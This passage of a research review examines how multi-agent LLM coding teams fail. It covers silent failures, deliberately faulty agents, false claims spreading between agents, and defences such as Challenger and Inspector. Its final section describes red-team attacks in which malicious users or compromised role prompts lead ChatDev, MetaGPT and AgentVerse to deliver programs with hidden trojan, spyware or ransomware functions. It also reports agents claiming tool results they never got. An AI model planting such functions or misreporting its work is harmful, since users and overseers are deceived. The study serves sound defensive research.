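Five extra successes out of 32 could also be luck, just from running the tasks again. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, investigated this problem with AG2, CrewAI (another framework for role-playing teams) and Magentic-One. They gave each framework the same 200 web tasks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and kept 536 failed runs out of 600.

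Restarting the whole task reproduced the same failure only 67.97% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero, so a failure that disappears after a repair may have disappeared without it. Full success by luck was much rarer. Rerunning the task, asking the team to reflect on its failed answer, and adding a critic agent were each tried three times, and the best of these methods rescued 6.90% of the failures. At that rate, chance would rescue one or two of ChatDev's 24 failed programs, though it might also break some of the eight that worked. Some of ChatDev's improvement is probably real, but the experiment is too small to show how much.

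Luan and colleagues then recorded every answer from the model and the tools, replayed the run unchanged up to a suspicious step, and intervened only there, with evidence of what had gone wrong. One such intervention rescued 20.15% of the failures, a big improvement on starting again.

### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that many of these failures will persist with better models, and that the way the team is organised will be to blame. They compare agent teams with human organisations, which can fail disastrously because of a bad structure even when everyone in them is capable.

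In the clearest recent test of the first part, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (*Ask Your Advisor*, 2026) ran Magentic-One on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The team of agents solved 18.0% of them with Gemini 3 Flash on a low reasoning setting and 62.0% with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on a high setting. With the framework unchanged, the switch in model and reasoning setting gained 44 percentage points, far more than either repair gained for ChatDev, though on different tasks. This is evidence against reading the conjecture as saying that models hardly matter, although the team still failed on 38% of the tasks with the stronger model.

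In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Flash was the orchestrator and could consult Gemini 3.1 Pro as an adviser. When Flash decided whether to ask, it did so only 0.41 times per task on average, usually near the end, and the team solved 29.3% of tasks. The team solved 48.0% when a separate program, which had learned from earlier runs when to call the adviser, made that decision instead.

Without an adviser, 86% of the failures on SWE-bench were mainly failures of verification. With the learned timing, that share fell to 34%, while 58% of the remaining failures occurred mainly because the working model received relevant advice and did not act on it. Sowietzki and colleagues had people check a sample to confirm this. When the team could consult the adviser up to ten times at every opportunity, ignored advice accounted for 71% of the remaining failures.

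Across all their experiments, ignored input made up 17.3% of failures, against 1.9% in the traces that Cemri and colleagues collected. Part of that difference is expected, because a team can only ignore an adviser if it has one, and the share grows as other failures disappear. The weaker model failed on 82% of the tasks without the adviser, so most of these cases are failures that the advice could have prevented, not ones that the adviser caused. But they do show that a team can include a stronger model without benefiting from it, since a bug can still ship after a reviewer has correctly flagged it in time to fix it.

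Teams also ignored advice much less often on customer-service tasks, where the rate stayed below 7% at every stage, so how often this happens depends on the kind of work.

Evidence from the past year is more mixed on the second part of the conjecture, that organisation is to blame. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that debate a question over several rounds. The questions included two sets of coding problems, and the agents ran on open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone on for more than one round.

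In 94.9% of these failed debates the agents failed to recover from a mistake, and in 83.4% something went wrong with how they reached agreement. The first figure is unsurprising, because a group that ends on the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful debates, none of them about coding, is more informative. At least one error also appeared in 91.2% of the successes, but those groups recovered. Reasoning errors were equally common in both sets, at 35%. But agents stuck with a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes.

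Changing how the agents were organised did little to reduce failures, although Cemri and colleagues' account might seem to suggest that a well-organised team would recover from errors better. Going from three agents to seven had no significant effect on the failure rate, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made the group switch between answers less often but did not make it right more often. Giving the agents a way to look up evidence cut failures on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues conclude that team structure mostly changes how groups fail. The result may not carry over to ChatDev, because software teams have to divide up work as well as agree on an answer, but it makes it harder to assume that better organisation would prevent failures.

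Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, ran 12 example agent teams built with several popular frameworks. They found that larger models brought inconsistent gains, and that the design of the team often affected cost, speed and accuracy more than the choice of model did.

Teams using much newer models than GPT-4o still fail in recognisable ways, which supports the weaker version of the conjecture. These experiments don't establish the stronger version, that organisation is the main thing left to fix. None of them used the most capable models of late 2026, and the jump from Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro is a good reason not to assume that today's failure rates will last.

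### Failures that look like success

In a *silent failure*, the run ends normally, with no crash or error message, but the result is wrong. The chess program that compiled is an example. Ma, Chen and colleagues found that failed runs often ended without a hard error signal, and that different language models disagreed when asked what had caused a failure. Luan and colleagues describe a Magentic-One run in which the team had to find a distance. The route planner returned no result, but the team reported an answer as though the planner had returned one.

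Silent failures are especially hard for an orchestrator to detect because it relies on status reports. Magentic-One's Orchestrator makes a new plan when the team keeps looping or stalling, but a confident wrong answer looks like progress. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash's orchestrator so rarely asked for advice, since the output showed no sign of a problem. A person watching the progress ledger would also have trouble noticing these failures.

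The agents' own checks don't reliably fill the gap with newer models either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 failure modes to agents that carry out investigations and found that wrong verification separated failed runs from successful ones more sharply than any other mode. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the three models, compared with 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. The work may be right even when the reasons for approving it are wrong, and then nobody has reason to fix the checker.

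Developers outside research labs may be slow to notice these failures. Ma, Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of teams running such systems in production evaluated them without formal benchmarks, relying instead on comparisons between live versions and feedback from experts and users. Users are more likely to report a crash than a body-mass index that is wrong by a few points, because they don't calculate the index themselves.

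### Failures outside the 14 modes

Cemri and colleagues built their list from traces of benchmark tasks, where the tools mostly work and the experimenters have set everything up. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) instead collected 1,196 separate failures from developers' problem reports and proposed fixes on GitHub, and compared them with 397 failures described in research papers.

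By their mapping, 63% of the GitHub failures belong to types with no counterpart among the 14. When they checked 50 of the failures one by one, the share was 78% (39 of 50). The most common type was an outside service or tool breaking or changing (26.3%), followed by agents misusing a tool (14.9%). Planning and misreading the situation hardly came up on GitHub, but research papers discussed them much more.

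This counts only partly against MAST, because Li and colleagues included single agents, which a list of team failures was never meant to cover, and nearly half of the GitHub failures (47.5%) had causes outside the agents. Developers also file GitHub reports when something visibly breaks, so silent failures will be scarce there. All 14 modes have some counterpart in the larger list, and MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together. Still, the shares in Cemri and colleagues' table describe teams under test conditions. A company that fixed all 14 modes would still have service outages, and its agents would have to decide how to respond.

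### Which of them are safety failures

Most of the failures above, including the Wordle and chess programs, are only poor performance. MAST has no label for damage, so the 1,642 traces don't give a rate of safety failures. One can still ask what would make each kind of failure dangerous.

When an agent's reasoning doesn't match its action, a single command can cause harm before anyone reviews it if the executor works on the user's real files. This mismatch is also the most common of the failures that let errors through, so on these figures it is the most concerning.

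Withholding or ignoring information becomes a safety failure when the information is a warning. If the phone agent had known that a login attempt would lock the user out of the account, withholding that warning would have harmed the user. The ignored advice on SWE-bench was about how to fix bugs, and ignoring it did no harm because the tasks were benchmark tests. Ignoring advice in the same way would be dangerous in a team working on live systems.

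Missing or incorrect verification doesn't cause harm by itself, but it lets through harm that began elsewhere. Repeating steps and failing to recognize when to stop, which together account for 28.1% of the labels, usually waste money and time. They do more harm when the repeated step has effects outside the conversation, such as sending a payment twice.

The closest figure to a direct count comes from GitHub, where Li and colleagues classed 62 of 1,196 failures (5.2%) as unsafe code execution, compared with 2 of 397 in research papers. This isn't an estimate of how often teams of agents run dangerous code, because the category includes agents working alone and the records came from a search of public projects up to August 2025. The gap between the two sources may partly reflect what people choose to report, but researchers who write about agent failures still seem to encounter this one far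 less often than developers do.

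## How one faulty agent's errors spread

Traces of ordinary runs show that errors get past reviewers, but they don't show how far a particular error spreads, because nobody chose where it began. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deliberately made one agent in a team unreliable without telling the others, then measured how much worse the team's final answers became.

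### Two ways to make an agent faulty

Huang and colleagues' first method, AutoTransform, uses a language model to rewrite the agent's profile (its role prompt). The model identifies the agent's job, lists ways to do it subtly wrong, and writes a new profile that makes the agent introduce such errors while still appearing to do its job. Because the agent produces the errors itself, the experimenters can't control how many there are. When they asked GPT-3.5 agents to put syntax errors in 20% of their lines of code, they got 1.56% on average. When they asked for 40%, they got 9.49%, with individual cases as high as 90%.

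The second method, AutoInject, alters an agent's messages before its teammates read them, without changing the agent itself. *P*ₘ is the probability that a message contains planted errors, and *P*ₑ is the share of lines that are wrong within such a message. By default, *P*ₘ is 1 and *P*ₑ is 0.2, so every message from the faulty agent has errors in a fifth of its lines. Few working agents make this many errors, so the main results are closer to a worst case than to typical performance.

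Huang and colleagues tested two teams for each of three structures. Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester. In Camel, an agent playing a user instructs an assistant. SPP is a single model playing several characters, and in MAD two debaters argue before a judge. The table gives each team's HumanEval score with GPT-3.5, first without faults and then with AutoInject inserting logic or syntax errors into every message from the faulty agent.

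| Team | Structure | Agents | Faulty agent | Agent with the last word | No faults | Wrong logic | Broken syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | 5 | Code Engineer | Test Engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | 3 | Coder | Tester | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 2 | Assistant | User | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 2–5 | Programmer | AI Assistant | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
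| MAD | Hierarchical | 3 | Debater | Judge | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | 4 | Solver | Critic | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

The tasks were HumanEval's 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate into English, and 80 judgments about which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

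### What one fault cost

Hierarchical teams lost 5.5 points on average, flat teams 10.5 and linear teams 23.7. These are points on a scale of 0 to 100, though the paper writes them as percentages, and they are averaged over tasks, models and both methods of introducing faults. The worst result came from linear teams running on GPT-4o, which fell from 67.2 to 30.1 when the faulty agent's profile was rewritten.

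Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top of the hierarchy with limiting the spread of errors. It sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job, so it can compare a bad version with the others. In a linear team, the next agent gets only one version and has to build on it.

Scores fell most on code, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 for arithmetic, 5.4 for judging chatbots and 4.7 for translation. This makes sense because one wrong line can make a program fail its tests, while a translation with one odd word is still mostly right.

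Rewritten profiles also did more harm with GPT-4o, the stronger model. They lowered scores by 11.4 points for GPT-3.5 teams and 18.2 for GPT-4o teams, while altered messages lowered them by 12.1 and 11.3 points, respectively. GPT-3.5 agents tended to lose track of their bad instructions as the conversation went on, and fixed their mistakes when teammates asked. GPT-4o agents followed the bad instructions more closely.

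Errors did more damage when they were spread across many messages than when they were concentrated in a few. GPT-3.5 teams writing code averaged 64.7 without faults. Their average fell to 47.5 when 60% of messages had errors in 20% of their lines, but only to 53.8 when 20% of messages had errors in 60% of their lines, although both arrangements spoil 12% of all lines. Other agents notice a message full of mistakes and ask for a correction. MetaGPT, Self-collaboration and MAD even did slightly better when the share of bad lines in the faulty messages rose from 40% to 60%.

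### Errors that look like good code

Logic errors lowered the average coding score to 39.2, while syntax errors lowered it only to 47.8. A syntax error such as a missing colon is easier to notice because it stops the program from running and looks unlike nearly all the code a model has seen in training. A loop that starts at 1 instead of 0 looks normal, so an agent has to understand the task to see the problem. In a sample of 80 logic errors that AutoInject planted, 23 involved ranges and off-by-one positions, and 20 were faulty calculations.

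The difference between syntax and logic errors is clearest in Self-collaboration, which runs its code through a compiler. Syntax errors lowered its score by less than one point, while logic errors lowered it by 35. But SPP and AgentVerse lost more points to syntax errors than to logic errors, so a team of agents can't be relied on to notice even obvious errors.

Agents may also trust what a message says about code over the code itself. In all six teams, a comment claiming that a bug was fixed could lead reviewers to accept code that was still wrong. Huang and colleagues think current models prioritize ordinary language over code.

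In a larger job, Camel, running on GPT-3.5, built a playable version of Snake. With a rewritten profile for the Assistant, the game still launched, but the snake moved at an uncontrollable speed and the left arrow sent it upwards. With altered messages, the game didn't start at all. In software that matters, the second failure is safer, since nobody would put a program that won't start into service.

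### Faults in the agents that give the orders

In the main experiments, the faulty agent was always one that carried out tasks. Huang and colleagues also made agents that assign tasks faulty by rewriting their profiles, and code scores were lower in those tests. Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty User and 29.3 with a faulty Assistant, and MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty Product Manager and 26.8 with a faulty Engineer. An Assistant whose role is to follow instructions has little reason to question a bad one. The gaps amount to seven or eight problems out of 164, so they suggest but don't establish that faulty task-assigning agents do more harm.

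AgentVerse's results on arithmetic were starker. It answered 16% of the questions correctly with a rewritten Solver. Adding a faulty Critic reduced this to 14%, but adding a faulty Planner reduced it to 2%, because all the other agents worked from the Planner's plan.

A faulty agent has a much larger effect when teammates can't easily check its claim. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source and counted the agents that came to rely on it. In LangGraph and CrewAI, where a central agent directs the workers, a notice planted in the central agent reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of the team in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In a wider test of six frameworks, a notice planted in the agent that starts the work reached every agent in five of them, including teams with reviewers.

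Xie and colleagues describe this spread with a model borrowed from epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the false claim in round *t*. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the teammates *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim, which they drop with probability δ each round. The second covers agents that don't yet hold it, each of which picks it up from a teammate holding it with probability β. For a group where everyone talks to everyone, the best fit was β = 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from one teammate then adopts it 37% of the time, and one that hears it from four adopts it 84% of the time.

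The fitted value of δ was between 0 and 0.025 in every structure, which means agents almost never dropped the claim once they had it. They could not easily disprove the notice from inside the conversation, so they would probably be quicker to drop a bug that made a test fail.

In the model, a small error tends to grow when βρ(*A*) > δ, where *A* is the matrix recording which agent reads which and ρ(*A*) is the size of its largest eigenvalue. In a five-agent group chat, ρ(*A*) is 4, so βρ(*A*) is about 1.5, which exceeds δ, and the error grows. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(*A*) is zero, so the rule predicts no growth, even though an error can still pass from each agent to the next until it reaches the end. The rule is therefore a poor guide to the linear teams that build software.

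### When an injected error helps

Some teams did better with a faulty agent. MAD, running on GPT-3.5, improved by up to 12.1% at judging chatbot answers when AutoInject altered its messages, and on GPT-4o it improved by up to 4.2% at coding.

In one Camel run, an injected error led the agents to fix an existing one. The Assistant had written a Fibonacci function that contained a mistake, and AutoInject added another below it. The User noticed only the injected error and asked for a correction, but the Assistant reviewed the function and fixed both. In MAD, a strange answer can also stop the debaters from repeating themselves, which they tend to do because they run on the same model.

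The benefit seems to come from agents rechecking their work and changing direction, not from the error itself. More conversation alone doesn't help. After AutoInject planted errors, Camel's successful runs averaged 8.89 rounds and its failed runs 11.57, so the extra rounds went to problems the agents couldn't solve anyway.

### Challenger and Inspector

Huang and colleagues designed two repairs to match their two kinds of fault. *Challenger* instructs each agent, in its profile, to check incoming messages for errors before starting its own job. *Inspector* is an extra agent that intercepts every message between the others and rewrites any it judges wrong. The researchers tested both on code, with Self-collaboration and Camel.

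Self-collaboration scored 76.2 without faults, 43.3 with a faulty profile, and 75.0 with the same faulty profile and both repairs. The share of the loss that the repairs recovered is therefore

(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) = 31.7 / 32.9 = 96.4%.

The number of problems the team solved fell from 125 to 71, then rose to 123 after the repair. The paper's abstract gives the recovery as 96.4% of *errors*, but the figure is the share of lost performance that was recovered. A repaired team may still make errors that don't change the final result.

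With a faulty profile, Inspector alone brought the score to 74.4 and Challenger alone brought it to 70.7. With altered messages, Challenger did better than Inspector, 72.0 to 67.7, and the two together recovered 93% of the loss.

This recovery is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The instructions for both repairs warned the agents about a malicious teammate. The warning was accurate in these tests, but a team in real use wouldn't know whether it had a faulty member. The repairs did little harm when no agent was faulty. Challenger lowered Self-collaboration's score by 1.6 points, and the two repairs together didn't lower it at all. HumanEval problems are also short enough for an Inspector to solve again from scratch, which it couldn't do with a large program. And since the Inspector can rewrite anything, a faulty Inspector could do more damage than a faulty coder.

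Later work on repair covers more kinds of failure. *MA-Mesh* (2026) proposes role-based self-healing for agent teams and tests it with garbled prompts, messages corrupted in transit and agents that suddenly stop.

### Does structure explain the ranking?

The individual coding scores make the ranking of structures look less secure. With wrong logic in every message, MetaGPT and AgentVerse both lost 23.2 points, although MetaGPT is linear and AgentVerse is hierarchical. AgentVerse started higher, so it lost a smaller share of its successes. Most of the hierarchical advantage came from MAD, which lost only 8.5 points. Linear teams lost an average of 29.3 points and flat teams 31.7, the reverse of their order in the overall ranking.

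Self-collaboration and SPP could only write code, so in the other three tasks MetaGPT was the only linear team and Camel was the only flat one.

The teams also differ in ways largely unrelated to who talks to whom. The faulty agent is half of Camel's team but a fifth of MetaGPT's. Self-collaboration has only one coder, so a faulty coder spoils the team's only program. When one of MAD's debaters is faulty, the other still offers the judge a sound answer. That second answer may be what protects MAD, and a linear team could have one too. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a team's structure is hard to separate from its prompts and implementation, which they left mostly as the original developers had tuned them.

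A test of two new four-agent teams, again using GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, came closer to isolating the effect of team structure. The accuracy of a team with one leader and three workers fell from 36% to 30% with a faulty profile and to 28% with altered messages. In a team in which all four agents talked to each other, it fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. The team with a leader lost less accuracy in both cases, but with 50 questions, the difference is one question for the faulty profile and two for the altered messages.

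Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, held more constant. In their tests each agent gives a random answer with probability *p* in every round, and they define resilience as

*R* = (1 / *F*(0)) ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p*,

where *F*(*p*) is the team's accuracy at error rate *p*. A team that faults don't affect scores 1, and one whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero scores 0.5. More agents and more links between them raised resilience. In one case study with the same number of agents, the same number of links and identical prompts, a hierarchical arrangement beat a centralised one. But a single round of prompt improvements by GPT-4o also raised resilience significantly. Random answers are also an easy kind of fault, because they rarely agree with one another.

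Other evidence points away from hierarchy. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, arranged seven agents in different shapes and made six of them faulty, using older models such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. On mathematics, a tree and a chain each got 7 of 10 questions right, while a fully connected group, in which every agent communicated with every other, got 9. On safety judgments, the tree got 3 and the fully connected group 8. A star-shaped team got 9 with a sound agent in the centre and 1 with a faulty one there. Ten questions per task is far too few to rank the shapes, but the eight-question difference from moving the sound agent is too large to dismiss. A hierarchy's reliability depends on the agent at the top, and Huang and colleagues' main experiments never made that agent faulty.

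### The ranking on newer models

Hierarchical teams again lost the fewest points when Huang and colleagues repeated some tests on LLaMA-3.1-70B. With faulty profiles, hierarchical teams lost 9.2 points, flat teams 37.8 and linear teams 61.9. With altered messages, hierarchical teams lost 20.5 points, linear teams 35.1 and flat teams 40.2. On arithmetic with o1-mini, an early reasoning model, hierarchical teams lost at most 18 points and linear teams up to 64.

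Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in *MAS-FIRE*, planting 15 types of fault in three teams running on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They measured the share of each team's normally solved tasks that it could still solve with a fault. When false information replaced facts in its messages, MetaGPT still solved 45.3% of those tasks with GPT-5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V3. The newer model helped, but this one kind of fault still made MetaGPT fail more than half the tasks it would otherwise solve. Without faults, it solves 99% of HumanEval with GPT-5.

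When given a broken plan, MetaGPT kept 55.9% of its successes on GPT-5. Table-Critic, a team in which a judge sends bad answers back for correction, kept more than 89% on both models. This difference supports the idea that linear teams are fragile, though Table-Critic was answering questions about tables while MetaGPT wrote code. MetaGPT did well against other faults. When essential information went missing, it kept over 90% of its successes because agents could look the information up in the shared message pool. Camel kept about 67% under the same fault.

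Jia and colleagues also tested roughly the reverse of Challenger by telling agents to trust their teammates without checking. MetaGPT then failed every task it had solved without that instruction. Table-Critic still solved 70.6% of such tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3% with GPT-5, whose judge agent obeyed the instruction and let errors pass. A checking agent's instructions have more effect when its model is more obedient, whether they improve the checking or weaken it.

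The ranking appears to reverse in the most recent large experiment. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran AutoGen teams on DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models, and deliberately dropped, delayed, truncated or corrupted messages between agents that were working correctly. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Switching to a flat structure fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while changing the model fixed at most 4.5%.

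However, "flat" here means the sequential team plus a direct line that carries a second, undamaged copy of the worker's evidence to the agent making the decision. The hierarchical team has a supervisor and one worker, with no second copy. The flat team's advantage appeared almost entirely when the fault hit the handoff that the direct line bypasses, and was below 0.7 points when the fault occurred earlier. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues damaged the evidence on every path, the flat team failed all 18 runs. A faulty worker would have much the same effect, because both copies would contain its mistake. The very low scores for the other two structures partly reflect strict marking, which could fail a correct answer if the supporting evidence hadn't arrived.

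A good structure helps more against some faults than others. AgentChaos (2026), a fault-testing tool, reports that five agent systems ranked in the same order across all four models it tried, but that persistent faults overrode the advantages of the better designs.

None of these newer experiments repeats the original comparison of six teams, so the ranking "hierarchical, then flat, then linear" has been shown only for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and a few models of similar age. Even for those models, the order of the last two depends on the kind of fault. There is stronger evidence that a chain is vulnerable when agents can't send work back and have no second source to check against, and this weakness also appears with GPT-5. A team leader protects against a faulty worker mainly by comparing its answer with another, so adding a manager to a team with a single coder may help very little.

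## Agents and users that plant hidden harmful functions

A body-mass calculator can work while also emailing everything the user types to a stranger. Because it doesn't fail, as a program usually does when an agent plants errors, nobody has a reason to look for a problem. In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse would deliver software like this.

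An attacker can plant a hidden harmful function through the user's request or through the agents' role prompts. In the first case, a malicious user asks a team of uncompromised agents for an ordinary program and adds that it should secretly do something harmful to whoever later runs it. In the second, an innocent user asks only for an ordinary program but becomes the victim because an attacker has added instructions to include the harmful function to the role prompts of one or more agents.

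Wang and colleagues expect the second case to become a practical concern as companies build specialist agents and others combine them into teams that nobody fully controls. Gan and colleagues describe a simpler attack, in which a malicious insider on ChatDev's development team alters one agent's role prompt. Users who can describe a program but can't read its code are the most exposed, and they are the people these frameworks are supposed to help.

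### The 480 test cases

Wang and colleagues took 40 ordinary requests from ChatDev's own collection of 1,200, choosing one at random from each of its 40 categories. They paired each request with 12 harmful behaviours, which makes 480 test cases. The behaviours belong to five families of malicious software:

- trojans, which send the user's input or personal data to an attacker, or connect to outside addresses that may supply malicious files
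- spyware, which watches the clipboard, the keyboard or the screen
- adware, which shows advertisements, opens advertising pages or puts advertisements in the clipboard
- ransomware, which encrypts files or locks the screen, demands that the user contact the attacker, and may delete files
- a virus, which copies code into other files

The 12 behaviours vary in seriousness. Ransomware is harmful whoever asks for it, but a user who wants an advertisement in the window of their own program may be doing nothing wrong. Adware accounts for 3 of them, and so for 120 of the 480 cases.

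Every agent in the main experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o graded the code of each finished program on a scale from 0 to 3, with 0 for no harmful code, 1 for harmful code that couldn't work, and 3 for a harmful function that works and stays hidden. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the team produced a program whose harmful function could run. The "reject rate" is the share in which agents either refused or delivered a harmless program.

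GPT-4o's grades matched those of human graders 86.34% of the time on 407 ChatDev programs. Agreement ranged from 75.76% for programs that open advertising pages to 97.20% for programs that display advertisements. All 407 programs came from the malicious-user case, and GPT-3.5 wrote them because too few attacks on GPT-4o-mini failed. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o graded programs from MetaGPT, AgentVerse or compromised agents. If the same agreement held everywhere, human graders would disagree with about 66 of every 480 grades. That level of agreement is high enough to trust the large gaps between frameworks, but not gaps of a few points.

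### What the teams delivered

The table gives attack success rates with and without Wang and colleagues' defence. The defended rates are the undefended rates minus the reductions the researchers report.

| Framework | Malicious user | Malicious user, with defence | Compromised agents | Compromised agents, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 20% | 71% | 26% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 5% | 84% | 77% |
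| AgentVerse | 71% | 22% | 45% | 3% |

Wang and colleagues tested seven combinations of compromised agents on each framework. These figures come from the most damaging combination, so they are closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve than to an average.

The programs scored about as well on ChatDev's quality measure as programs made without an attack. This isn't very surprising, because the measure doesn't directly penalize extra behavior. A user who tries the calculator and gets the right answer wouldn't notice the extra behavior either.

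According to Wang and colleagues, MetaGPT probably resisted malicious users best because it sends the user's request only to the first agent, the Product Manager, while ChatDev and AgentVerse broadcast it to the whole team. They suggest that AgentVerse resisted compromised agents best because its agents discuss the work in repeated rounds, which prevents any one agent from controlling an entire phase, as it could in the stricter sequence of ChatDev and MetaGPT.

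Both explanations are conjectures. The frameworks also differ in their prompts and roles, and Wang and colleagues did not vary one feature at a time. They also had to adapt AgentVerse, because it isn't specifically a software framework, and rewrote its criteria for running another round. The first conjecture could be tested directly by broadcasting the request to all of MetaGPT's agents and checking whether the success rate rose from 45% towards ChatDev's 93%.

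*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the ranking with compromised agents. It tested attacks meant to make coding teams carry out an attacker's instructions, also using GPT-4o-mini. The attacks succeeded in 100% of cases with MetaGPT, 81% with AutoGen and 48% with AgentVerse. They came through messages and other inputs as well as role prompts, so the percentages aren't directly comparable across the two studies. An and colleagues also prefer a different explanation for the ranking, that AgentVerse includes a critic.

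### Which agents an attacker would choose

The seven combinations covered design, coding and testing agents alone, in pairs and all together. In ChatDev, compromising only the testing phase gave the highest success rate, while compromising only the design phase gave a rate close to zero. In MetaGPT and AgentVerse, coding was the most damaging single phase to compromise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the later phases need the strictest security checks.

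ChatDev's programmer works in both the coding and testing phases, and Wang and colleagues treated the two appearances as separate agents. A compromised testing phase therefore includes a programmer that can insert code after the main coding is finished, when few checks remain, which helps explain ChatDev's result. MetaGPT's tester writes tests rather than the program itself, which may be why its Engineer was the better target. If this explanation is right, the most dangerous agent is the last one that can change the program's code, regardless of its role.

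An older experiment found the reverse. *Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a team of three agents to write harmful role prompts for other agents, and tested them on ChatDev with GPT-3.5. When the researchers altered the design phase, ChatDev failed to refuse 90.3% of harmful requests and gave fully harmful answers to 34.7%. When they altered the testing phase, both figures were zero. Among individual agents, the chief product officer was the most effective target and the reviewer the least.

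The difference probably comes from what the user asked for. Tian and colleagues gave the team openly harmful requests, so if the design agents refused, the job would stop and changing the tester's instructions would have no effect. In the compromised-agent case, the user asks for a harmless calculator, which no agent has a reason to refuse, and the attacker needs an agent that can write the harmful function into the code. Which agent most needs protection therefore depends on whether the harm comes from the user's request or from a compromised agent.

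### Why compromising everyone worked less well

Compromising all the agents was not the most effective attack on any of the three frameworks. In ChatDev, the success rate was lower when both the coding and testing agents were compromised than when only the testing agents were. Wang and colleagues suggest that the testing agents keep the output of earlier phases in memory, and that a build-up of harmful content there triggers the model's safety training. They also suggest that a compromised agent's honest task conflicts with its secret one, and that compromising more agents creates more of these conflicts.

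*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave malicious personalities to agents in Camel, AutoGen, MetaGPT and AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent program, mostly using GPT-3.5. It measured how often all the agents behaved dangerously in the same round. On harmful tasks, this rate fell from 32.3% in the first round to 24.4% in the third with Camel, and from 13.6% to 7.5% with AutoGen. Zhang and colleagues called this effect self-reflection.

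The parallel is loose, though. In a smaller test on AutoGen, Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack after every agent's message. The rate dropped from 44.6% in the first round to 3.1% in the third on harmful tasks, but changed little on ordinary tasks, from 71.6% to 73.3%. A build-up of harmful content seems to stop the agents mainly when the task itself is openly harmful, which the innocent user's task is not.

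A more mundane possibility is that several agents trying to insert the same function interfere with one another and break it, and a broken function doesn't count as a success.

### Thirteen models on ChatDev

Wang and colleagues repeated the malicious-user case on ChatDev with a range of models. The table's last column is what remains after subtracting the first two, and probably represents mostly programs whose harmful code didn't work.

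| Model | Harmful function could run | Refused or harmless | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.9% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| o3 | 81.1% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8% | 5.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7% | 5.2% | 18.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 10.6% | 14.6% |
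| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 12.5% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.2% | 7.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.9% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 9.6% | 48.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are, in most cases, more vulnerable. I think "more competent" describes the pattern better. Between the smallest and largest Llama models, the success rate nearly doubled, but the reject rate also rose slightly, from 9.6% to 11.7%. The share of cases that were neither successful nor rejected fell from 48.1% to 10.0%. The small model seems to have been about as willing as the large one to write the harmful function, but much worse at getting it to work.

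In An and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average attack success rate of three models, below both the more advanced GPT-4o and the small Qwen2.5-7B, so the results don't fit a simple ranking by ability. A model's rank against one attack is also a poor guide to how it will do against a different one.

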